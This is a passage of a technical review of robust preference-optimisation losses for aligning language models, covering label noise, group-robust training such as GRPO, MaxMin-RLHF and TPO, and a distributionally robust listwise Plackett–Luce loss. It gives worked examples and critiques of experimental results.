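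DPO-PRO wins at $\alpha = 0.6$, but there the noise reverses the majority on every pair, so a policy does better the less it learns. All the training probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. At $\rho = 0.1$, this is inside the range where DPO-PRO's target is equal scores, so the policy should stay almost where it started. That setting has the highest reward-model win rate in its column.

Another problem with the Dr. DPO comparison is that the baseline has a positive exponent in the paper's appendix, as in KLDPO. If the code follows the appendix, the rows labelled Dr. DPO are results for the opposite method.

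In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B had to turn instructions such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function for allocating calls in a maternal health programme in India. The charity ARMMAN runs the programme, and its health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With noise at $\alpha = 0.3$, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. DPO-PRO's gain of almost 29 points with corrupted labels is hard to explain as robustness, and probably means that results vary a great deal between runs.

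### Mistakes and minority views

A label that goes against the majority may be an error or a sincere preference, and the training loss has to treat it as one or the other. Suppose again that 80% of a large set of labels favour A over B. The table shows what each method learns from these labels and the average loss of the resulting policy in two cases. In the first, the other 20% were mistakes and everyone prefers A. In the second, they were sincere and future users are evenly divided between A and B.

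| Method | Predicted share for A | Loss if everyone prefers A | Loss if users split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 94% | 0.06 | 1.45 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 88% | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| DPO | 80% | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 74% | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 67% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 67% | 0.41 | 0.75 |

rDPO and Dr. DPO exaggerate the majority, and the other three methods moderate it. In this example Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's gap by $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$ and KLDPO multiplies it by $\tau/(\tau+1)$. At Dr. DPO's default of $\beta' = 1$ the gap has no finite optimum, and the policy heads towards ignoring the 20% altogether. Xu and colleagues note that the Dr. DPO paper has no experiments on preference shift, and by this calculation the method should do worse than DPO under one.

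cDPO belongs with the worst-case methods, despite its origin as a remedy for noise. If an adversary may reverse each label with probability up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss of a correctly ordered pair is exactly the cDPO loss. This may be why it does so poorly in tests with random flips, where the policy needs to trust the majority more and not less.

Choosing a method is easier when one knows where the labels came from. Hurried crowd workers answering questions with a clear right answer make the kind of error that rDPO and Dr. DPO can remove. Questions of tone, politics or taste call for a more moderate approach. A developer who has several votes per pair can use DPO-PRO's soft labels, which at least record where people disagree.

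None of these losses helps much when many labels are wrong in the same way, which Dong warns can happen with preference labels. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, the policy soon learns to predict their choices. The mislabelled pairs then have low losses, so Dr. DPO upweights them and downweights the pairs in which an annotator correctly chose the shorter answer.

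## Robustness across groups of people

Labels that go against the majority often come from people who consistently want something different. If the trainer knows which group each label came from, it can restrict the adversary to changing the mix of groups. Training then focuses on whichever group the policy serves worst.

### Why the average favours the majority

Suppose group 1 supplies 80% of the labels and prefers response A to response B 90% of the time, while group 2 supplies the other 20% and prefers A 20% of the time. Together they choose A in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2 = 76\%$ of cases, so DPO learns a score gap of 1.15.

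| Training objective | Predicted share for A | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (DPO) | 76% | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Loss of the worst group | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Separate scores for each group | 90% and 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

DPO leaves group 2 worse off than an untrained policy would, since an untrained policy scores both responses equally and gives everyone a loss of 0.69. But worst-group training does no better than equal scores, because scoring either A or B higher raises the loss for one of the groups. The same happens whenever two groups disagree about which response is better and the policy has to treat them alike. Worst-group training can achieve more if the policy's input shows who is asking, or if the groups mostly ask about different things and compete only for the model's capacity.

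### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, tell the policy whom it is answering by adding the group's name to the prompt. With $D_g$ for the pairs from group $g$ and $m$ for the number of groups, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GR}} = \max_{g}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_g) = \max_{q}\,\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_g),$$

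where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training alternates between the weights and the policy:

1. Draw a labelled pair from the whole dataset and compute its DPO loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the weight of the pair's group by $e^{\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and the group supplied $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$.

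The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being sampled less often. The weights build up over time, so a group whose losses have been high for many steps keeps a high weight. In the two-group example with a shared score, the weights balance at 43% for group 1 and 57% for group 2.

The method's initials, GRPO, usually stand for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method whose "groups" are sets of responses to one prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that this other method also favours dominant preferences, because it normalises rewards as if all samples were interchangeable. Their variant normalises each reward against past rewards from the user's own preference group.

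For log-linear policies, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the robust loss of the averaged parameters approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The bound gets looser as the smallest group shrinks. Sampling every group equally often gives a tighter bound, but they chose the version above because it was numerically more stable.

The paper also shows that making the reward-maximisation step robust, instead of the preference loss, does not change the best policy. Because the prompt includes the group, the policy can answer each group separately, so one policy is best for all groups at once. By the same reasoning, a flexible enough model with enough data could minimise every group's DPO loss at the same time, so the method's group weights matter only when data, parameters or training steps are scarce.

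### The opinion experiments

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 572 examples from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan, and held out a fifth for validation and testing. Each prompt named the country, and the response was the letter of an answer. They treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and another answer, chosen at random, as the rejected one.

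Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses squared error to fit the gap in log-ratios to a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than plain IPO, and a smaller difference between the best and worst groups. They show these results only in charts.

The weights rose for the two groups on which the model was least accurate at the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so the usual remedy of giving small groups more weight would have made its position worse.

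The stated goal was to match each country's distribution of opinions, but the training pairs mark only the country's most popular answer as preferred. A minority view that 40% of Egyptians hold can therefore appear only as a losing response. The method protects each country's majority opinion from being overridden by other countries' opinions, but it doesn't protect minority opinions within a country.

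Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained instead on the distribution of beliefs within a country. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's opinions and the population's, where lower is closer. For the United States, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 with their method. For Pakistan, the figures were 0.126, 0.328 and 0.083. In both cases, DPO moved the model's opinions away from those of the population it had learned from.

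In a simpler test, Ramesh and colleagues created two artificial groups with opposed rewards and 300 preference pairs. Group-robust training had a lower worst-group loss than both plain training and weighting by group size. When the groups differed only in size, weighting by size did almost as well. When the groups had equal amounts of data and judged the same features in opposite ways, robust IPO overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst group than plain IPO did. Robust DPO still did best in this case.

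### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work with reward models and don't tell the policy which group it is answering. They learn a reward $r_u$ for each subpopulation $u$ and then solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In each round, MaxMin-RLHF finds the subpopulation with the lowest average reward under the current policy and makes a PPO update for that group alone. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the common practice of training on a fixed mixture of rewards. In MaxMin-RLHF, an adversary picks the mixture instead.

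When the groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues find them by clustering the annotators. They start with a chosen number of reward models and assign each annotator to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability. They then refit each model on the pairs labelled by its annotators, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. This method needs no demographic information, but it needs annotator identities, several labels per person and a guess at the number of groups.

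The MaxMin-RLHF paper argues against using a single reward because it learns the average of the groups' preferences. In the two-group example, the pooled 76% is 14 points from group 1's preference and 56 points from group 2's. The paper proves that the resulting policy falls further short of the best policy for a group the more unusual the group's preferences are and the smaller its share of the data. It calls this an impossibility result, but the result compares one shared policy with a policy tailored to the group. The MaxMin-RLHF method also produces one shared policy, so it can only divide the shortfall more evenly.

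Taking the minimum over groups also requires comparing rewards between groups. Preference data can't justify this, just as it can't justify comparing rewards between prompts. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by using a DPO loss, which depends only on differences between scores.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators with two opposed sets of preferences, and the clustering assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices and how often the final policy beat the original Tulu2-7B model by each group's standards.

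| Training | Reward accuracy, group A | Reward accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

With a two-to-one majority, reward accuracy for the minority fell below chance. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from an even mix of users, so the fair comparison is with the model in the 1:1 row, which it beats by 8 points for group B and 1.5 for group A. With two other pairs of opposed preferences, its average lead over the 1:1 model was 1.4 and 2.4 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The evidence that reward accuracy fell for the minority is therefore much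 stronger than the evidence that MaxMin-RLHF helps.

### TPO: three nested shifts

Both methods keep the preferences within each group fixed. *TPO*, a tri-level method by Jian and Yang, lets the mix of groups, the prompts within a group and the preferences given a prompt all change, but keeps the responses fixed.

The adversary first picks the worst label probabilities for each prompt and pair of responses. It then moves the prompts within each group, taking those label changes into account, and finally picks the mix of groups with the highest loss. Each of these three levels has its own radius, so a large change at one level doesn't reduce the change allowed at another.

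The label step has a simple solution. If $m$ is the score gap of a pair, $\ell(m)$ its DPO loss and $\rho_S$ the largest share of labels that the adversary may reverse, the worst-case loss is $\ell(m)+\rho_S\max(m,0)$. This is conservative DPO for pairs that the policy orders correctly and plain DPO for the rest. With $n_g$ pairs in group $g$, and up to a constant, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in D_g}\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell(m_i)+\rho_S\max(m_i,0)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big],$$

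where $\delta$ shifts the embedding of the prompt, $m_i$ is the score gap after the shift, and $\gamma$ is the price of shifting. Each training step has three parts:

1. Move each prompt's embedding in the direction that raises its loss, within a fixed radius. Jian and Yang used a single gradient step.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, then project the weights back to within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the groups' shares in the training data.
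3. Update the policy on the weighted loss, holding the shifted prompts and the weights fixed.

Jian and Yang prove that the parameter error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group has 3% of the data, the bound is about 2.4 times as large as it would be if $n$ were the size of the whole dataset.

### TPO's results

Jian and Yang built their test from short social-media texts, with a reward that mixed fear and anger as in the WDPO experiments. They sorted the examples into six groups by clustering the text embeddings. The groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data, but each had an equal share of the group-shift test. The table gives accuracy on that test, averaged over three runs.

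| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 76.2 | 88.2 | 83.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.7 | 77.1 | 84.7 | 79.9 |
| WDPO | 82.7 | 78.9 | 87.2 | 80.9 |
| TPO, group level only | 83.0 | 76.8 | 88.6 | 83.4 |
| TPO, all levels | 84.6 | 81.7 | 89.1 | 83.5 |

The full method scores highest in every column, but its worst-group lead over DPO on Llama is negligible. When all three shifts occur at once, its worst-group accuracy is 79.9% on Qwen and 83.2% on Llama, compared with 78.8% and 81.2% for WDPO and 76.4% and 82.6% for DPO. KLDPO appears in the paper's comparison of objectives but not in its experiments.

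Reweighting the groups barely helped the worst group, even in the test designed for it. On Qwen, the prompt level alone reached 80.4%, so most of the gain came from shifting the embeddings. This seems to count against the view in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that robust training should concentrate on the labels. But the embedding shifts may help only as general regularisation, since the full method also raised Llama's accuracy on the unshifted test from 88.8% to 90.6%.

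The group-only version is also a poor approximation of the method of Ramesh and colleagues, though Jian and Yang treat that method as a special case of it. The equal-share test mix has a total-variation distance of 0.32 from the training mix, but the largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. Ramesh and colleagues put no limit on how far the weights can move, and they include the group's name in the prompt. The six clusters also aren't groups of people. The same mixture of fear and anger determined the labels in every cluster, so the experiment contains no disagreement between groups.

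Larger models gained more over DPO. Averaged over the four shifted tests, accuracy was 4.0 points higher than with DPO for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.2 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B. But DPO did worse on these models than on their smaller versions, which left more room for improvement.

### Missing labels, noisy groups and the average

Most preference datasets don't record who gave each label. Clustering the annotators is a good option if the data identifies them, and Ramesh and colleagues also suggest consulting experts. Clustering the text, as Jian and Yang did, finds topics rather than the people who disagree about them. The method of Ramesh and colleagues needs group names even after training, because its prompts contain them. *A-IPO* (2025) infers the user's intent from the prompt instead of relying on predefined groups. On region-specific opinions with GPT-2 Large, it scored 77.8, compared with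 70.1 for DPO and 70.7 for the method of Yao and colleagues.

The group with the highest loss may also be the one with the noisiest labels. Suppose two groups both prefer response A, but the first chooses it 95% of the time and the second, whose annotators are in a hurry, only 60%. No policy can bring the second group's loss below 0.67, so worst-group training fits that group alone and predicts 60% for everyone. If the prompt identifies the group, the model can make a separate prediction for each. But the second group's loss stays higher however well the model fits it, so its weight approaches 100% and the first group gets almost no training.

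Limiting how far the weights can move, as TPO does, reduces this problem but protects only against smaller shifts. Another remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any policy could reach on that group. In the example, this raises the shared prediction to about 80%. Estimating that lowest loss requires repeated labels on the same pairs.

Protecting the worst group usually costs the others something. Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise,

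$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_g) + \chi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_g),$$

with fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1. In their artificial data, raising $\chi$ steadily lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average. In the first example of this section, with $\mu_g$ equal to each group's share of the data, $\chi = 0.2$ cuts group 2's loss from 1.20 to 0.92 and raises the average only from 0.55 to 0.58. From $\chi = 0.46$ upwards, the policy scores A and B equally. A small $\chi$ therefore buys most of its protection cheaply, but Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose it. When the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, they report no significant advantage over ordinary training.

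## A robust listwise loss: uncertainty about the ranking itself

The robust preference losses described so far train on pairs, whose labels can be wrong in only one way, but a ranking of four responses can be wrong in 23 ways. A judge may swap two answers of nearly equal quality, put a confident but false answer first, or sort the bottom of the list carelessly. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) adapts the Plackett–Luce loss to this problem. Its adversary can change the order of the responses, but not the prompt or the responses themselves.

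### Moving probability off the recorded ranking

Take one prompt with $K$ responses and a recorded ranking $\sigma^\star$. The adversary may replace $\sigma^\star$ by a probability distribution $P$ over all $K!$ rankings, as long as $P$ stays within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the recorded label. The recorded label puts all its probability on one ranking, so the distance is simply

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\sigma^\star) = 1 - P(\sigma^\star).$$

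The adversary can therefore move a probability of at most $\rho$ from the recorded ranking to any other rankings.

DPO-PRO similarly restricts its adversary to a single preference probability per pair. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* adds a practical reason not to let the adversary change the responses, which is that many teams now train in rounds and keep replacing old responses with new ones.

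Write $\ell(\sigma)$ for the Plackett–Luce loss of the list under ranking $\sigma$, and suppose the adversary moves an amount $\epsilon \le \rho$. The expected loss is $(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\sigma^\star)$ plus the losses of the other rankings, weighted by the probabilities they received. The adversary does best by giving the whole amount to the ranking with the highest loss. That loss is at least as high as $\ell(\sigma^\star)$, so moving more probability never hurts the adversary, and it uses the full $\rho$. The robust loss is then

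$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^\star) + \rho\,\max_{\sigma}\,\ell(\sigma).$$

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, derived the same formula for image classifiers. There the adversary moves a fraction of each label to the class with the lowest score, which is easy to find among ten classes. Rankings have far more possible labels, since a list of eight items has 40,320 orders and a list of ten has about 3.6 million.

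### Finding the worst ranking with one sort

No search is necessary, because the worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. To see why, write the loss of a ranking with scores $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_K$ from top to bottom as

$$\ell(\sigma) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{g_j}.$$

(The last stage adds $-g_K + \log e^{g_K} = 0$, so including it changes nothing.) The first sum is the same for every order. In the second sum, each term covers the responses still in the pool at one stage.

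Now suppose we swap two adjacent responses in the ranking, where the upper one has score $a$ and the lower one has a smaller score $b$. Both are in the pool until the judge has picked the upper one, and neither is in the pool after the judge has picked the lower one. The swap therefore changes only the log term for the stage where the judge picks the lower one, from $\log(e^b + R)$ to $\log(e^a + R)$, where $R$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all responses below the pair. Since $a > b$, the loss goes up.

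Therefore, if a ranking places a higher score directly above a lower one, swapping the two increases the loss. These swaps end only when the scores are in ascending order, so that order has the highest loss.

Suppose A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. Swapping one adjacent pair at a time changes the ranking from A, B, C (loss 0.721) to B, A, C (1.535), then B, C, A (3.535) and finally C, B, A (3.721). If A, B, C is the recorded ranking and $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is $0.9 \times 0.721 + 0.1 \times 3.721 = 1.021$.

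One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the implicit score of each response, as in ordinary listwise DPO.
2. Compute the Plackett–Luce loss of the recorded ranking.
3. Sort the responses by score, lowest first, and compute the Plackett–Luce loss of that order.
4. Add the two losses with weights $1-\rho$ and $\rho$, and take a gradient step while holding the sorted order fixed.

The language model runs only in the first step, so the correction adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

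*Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same swapping argument in the other direction to prove that the descending order is the Plackett–Luce model's only peak. Under the robust loss, once the policy agrees with the label, the adversary's distribution has two peaks, one at the recorded ranking and a small one at its reverse. No Plackett–Luce model has two peaks, so the policy can only approximate this distribution.

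For three responses and $\rho = 0.1$, the best compromise scores A 1.59 above B and B 2.29 above C. The adversary's distribution puts 90% probability on the ranking A, B, C and 10% on C, B, A. The policy's scores imply a probability of 74% for A, B, C, only 0.3% for C, B, A, and about 26% for the other four rankings combined.

### A penalty on wide score gaps

The robust loss also equals the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ times the difference between the worst ranking's loss and the recorded ranking's. When the policy orders the list correctly, this difference grows with the gaps between the scores. The table shows the effect of widening these gaps for the ranking A, B, C.

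| Scores of A, B, C | Ordinary loss | Loss of the worst ranking | Robust loss, $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.72 | 3.72 | 1.02 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.27 | 6.27 | 0.87 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.10 | 9.10 | 1.00 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so training pushes a policy that can fit each list separately to keep widening them. The robust loss eventually starts rising again as the gaps grow.

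Narrower gaps may help even when no labels are wrong. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that both the Bradley–Terry and the Plackett–Luce model become fragile when preferences are nearly certain, though Plackett–Luce less so. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A beats C 50% of the time. If A's rate against B rises to 99.9%, a change that few datasets could detect, the model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time.

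For a list of two, let $m$ be the score gap in favour of the preferred response. If $m$ is positive, the worst ranking is the reversed pair, and the robust loss is $\ell(m) + \rho m$. This is label smoothing, or conservative DPO, with a flip rate of $\rho$. If $m$ is negative, the recorded label is already the worst one, so the loss is plain DPO. *TPO* handles its labels in the same way.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) starts from a preference probability instead of a single recorded label, and lets the adversary shift it by up to $\rho$ either way. The robust loss is the ordinary one plus $\rho\,|m|$, so the penalty applies whichever response the policy favours. The difference matters when labels conflict. If 80% of the labels favour response A and $\rho = 0.1$, the policy learns from the version with recorded labels that 72% of people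 prefer A, because the adversary can make only the agreeing labels worse. It learns 70% from Li and colleagues' version and 80% from plain DPO.

The robust ranking loss therefore weakens the learned preference for the majority ranking, as conservative DPO and KLDPO do. Its main motivation is wrong rankings, but it does not detect them.

### What happens to a list with a wrong label

The correction is largest for labels closest to the policy's own ranking. In the example at $\rho = 0.1$, it adds 0.30 to the loss of the ranking A, B, C and 0.10 to that of C, A, B. It adds nothing to the loss of C, B, A, the reverse of the policy's order, so it does not reduce the influence of the most damaging label a list can have.

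The robust loss does little better on a less extreme error. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the policy ranks them correctly, but a careless judge has moved C to the top, giving C, A, B. A gradient step on the ordinary loss raises C's score by 0.91 and lowers A's by 0.40. A step on the robust loss raises C's score by the same amount but lowers A's by 0.50. This is slightly more harmful, because the adversary also attacks the response the policy ranks first. Dr. DPO would instead have reduced the weight of this list.

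The correction can protect against a wrong label only once the policy starts to fit the wrong order. It then pushes against that order too and limits how strongly the policy favours it. When the label is the correct order A, B, C, the correction also roughly halves the push on A, from 0.33 to 0.16. The policy ends up less confident in everything it has learned, which helps if overconfidence in bad labels was causing the harm.

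### The offline guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove that training reaches the best robust policy when the lists are fixed in advance and the policy is log-linear. Each stage of the Plackett–Luce loss is then a linear function of the parameters plus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. The loss of the worst ranking is the maximum of $K!$ convex functions, so it is also convex. The robust loss is a positively weighted sum of these two losses, so it is convex too, and any local minimum is global.

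Let the feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the parameters length at most $B$. The gradient for any list is then at most $2KL$ long, with scores on a scale where $\beta = 1$. After $T$ steps of a standard stochastic method that keeps the parameters within the allowed length, the averaged parameters satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\bar\theta_T)\big] - \min_\theta J(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{2B\sqrt{4K^2L^2 + s^2/b}}{\sqrt T},$$

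where $J$ is the average robust loss, $b$ the batch size and $s^2$ a bound on the variance of the gradient. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ lists. For lists of four with $L = B = 1$ and negligible gradient noise, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 25,600 steps.

In Mandal and colleagues' analysis, robust DPO needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples for the same kind of result, because small batches underestimate the worst-case loss. With the robust listwise loss, the worst ranking of a list depends only on that list's scores, so even a batch of one gives an unbiased gradient. But this also makes the adversary more powerful in another respect, since it can corrupt every list at once.

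The ordinary Plackett–Luce loss has the same guarantee with the same constants, so by this measure the robust loss needs no extra data. But the theorem covers only how quickly training minimises the robust loss, not whether the resulting policy orders responses better than one trained with the ordinary loss when labels are wrong. Convexity also fails for neural networks, and even for log-linear policies once the policy generates its own lists, a case that Wu and colleagues treat separately.

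### Two ways to corrupt a ranking

In the experiments with fixed lists, Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's lists of four responses and corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses whose annotation scores are closest. Top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place. They corrupted 40% or 100% of the training rankings and left the test rankings unchanged.

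The two kinds of corruption differ in severity. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four reverses one of the six pairs, so the corrupted ranking has a Kendall's τ of 0.67 with the original. Moving the last response to the top reverses three pairs, which gives a τ of 0.

Corruption that swaps two nearly tied responses may sometimes do no harm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 frequently gave two UltraFeedback responses the same score because they were nearly equal in quality. Either order is about equally good for such a pair.

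The original rankings are also uncertain. When Cui and colleagues had three people compare 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other test sets, GPT-4's judgments matched an individual annotator's 59.7% of the time and the majority's 68.6%. Ties counted as a third answer, so random guessing would have given 33%. The "clean" test therefore measures agreement with GPT-4's rankings, including their errors.

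Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each trained policy scored the four responses to each test prompt, and the table gives Kendall's τ between the resulting order and the original ranking. The pairwise methods, which trained on a chosen and a rejected response, were DPO, Mandal and colleagues' total-variation DPO with a radius of 0.1, and Xu and colleagues' KLDPO with a temperature of 1. PL stands for Plackett–Luce.

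| Model and training labels | DPO | Total-variation DPO | KLDPO | PL | Robust PL, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust PL, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| 0.6B, near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B, top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
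| 0.6B, top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 8B, near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B, near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B, top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B, top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

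### Small gains at one radius, losses at the other

At $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss does better than the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss in all eight corrupted settings and worse in both clean ones. With clean labels, it lowers Kendall's τ by 0.012 for the 0.6B model and 0.015 for the 8B model. Most of the gains with corrupted labels are about as small. The exception is top-rank corruption of every list, where the robust loss raises τ from 0.119 to 0.154 for the 0.6B model and from 0.103 to 0.146 for the 8B model. The 8B model then orders 57% of pairs correctly instead of 55%, which recovers only about a sixth of the drop from the 68% it reaches after training on clean labels.

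Doubling the radius to 0.10 removes the benefit. The robust loss then does worse than the ordinary loss in seven of the eight corrupted settings and better by 0.002 in the eighth. For the 8B model with all top ranks corrupted, Kendall's τ falls to 0.076, compared with 0.103 for the ordinary loss.

Using the whole list protected the models more than the robust correction did. With every top rank corrupted, DPO scores 0.036 and 0.039, while the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss stays above 0.1. DPO does worse because each corrupted ranking puts a worse response first, so it never trains on the best response as the chosen one. The full ranking still places the best response second, above two others, and a model trained with the listwise loss can learn from those comparisons.

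The robust pairwise methods do even worse than DPO in this setting, probably because they give extra weight to the mislabelled pairs. Wu and colleagues tuned both methods only on the 0.6B model with 40% near-tie corruption, and found that mild reweighting worked best. They did not test conservative DPO, rDPO or Dr. DPO, so the comparison includes no pairwise method designed for wrong labels. It also lacks a simpler listwise control, such as stopping earlier or mixing in the average loss over all rankings, which would show whether the adversary matters or any restraint on the scores would work as well.

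Filtering is another alternative that takes little compute. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that removing pairs whose labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores improved DPO on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen model.

### How much the results vary between runs

Wu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated seeds, although a training run with fixed lists took only about an hour on their machines. But some settings appear in both a main comparison and a test of different radii, with different results.

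| Setting | Loss | Main comparison | Test of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | PL | 0.288 | 0.291 |
| | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | 0.276 | 0.282 |
| | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ | 0.284 | 0.261 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, top-rank, 40% | PL | 0.214 | 0.203 |
| | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | 0.232 | 0.226 |
| | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ | 0.219 | 0.206 |

Results for the same setting can thus differ by up to 0.023, more than most of the gains. A radius of 0.10 lowers the score on clean labels by 0.004 in the main comparison and by 0.030 in the other. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher when trained with DPO on near-tie labels (0.365) than on clean ones (0.333), which also suggests noise, because corrupted labels are very unlikely to be better training data.

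The size of the test set explains some of this. In the radius tests on Qwen3-0.6B, every accuracy is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests 300 test prompts. With that many lists of four, each Kendall's τ has a standard error of nearly 0.03. Comparing two losses on the same prompts cancels part of this error, but differences of 0.01 are still well within it.

The best evidence for the method is that the sign of its effect hardly varies. The appendix adds six corrupted settings on Qwen2.5 models, and the loss with $\rho = 0.05$ beats the ordinary one in all of them, for a total of 14 wins out of 14. The average gain is 0.018. On clean labels it loses all four comparisons, by 0.010 on average. No single comparison is convincing, but this pattern would be unlikely if the correction did nothing. The large gain on the 8B model is probably partly luck, because the theory doesn't predict a sharp rise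 at $\rho = 0.05$ followed by a fall below the ordinary loss at 0.10. With the same corruption on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the robust loss scored 0.082 and 0.079 at these two radii, compared with 0.051 for the ordinary loss.

The robust loss can improve the overall ranking while picking the best response less often. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with 40% top-rank corruption, the robust loss at $\rho = 0.05$ raised Kendall's τ from 0.214 to 0.232 but lowered the rate of picking the best response from 35.3% to 32.7%.

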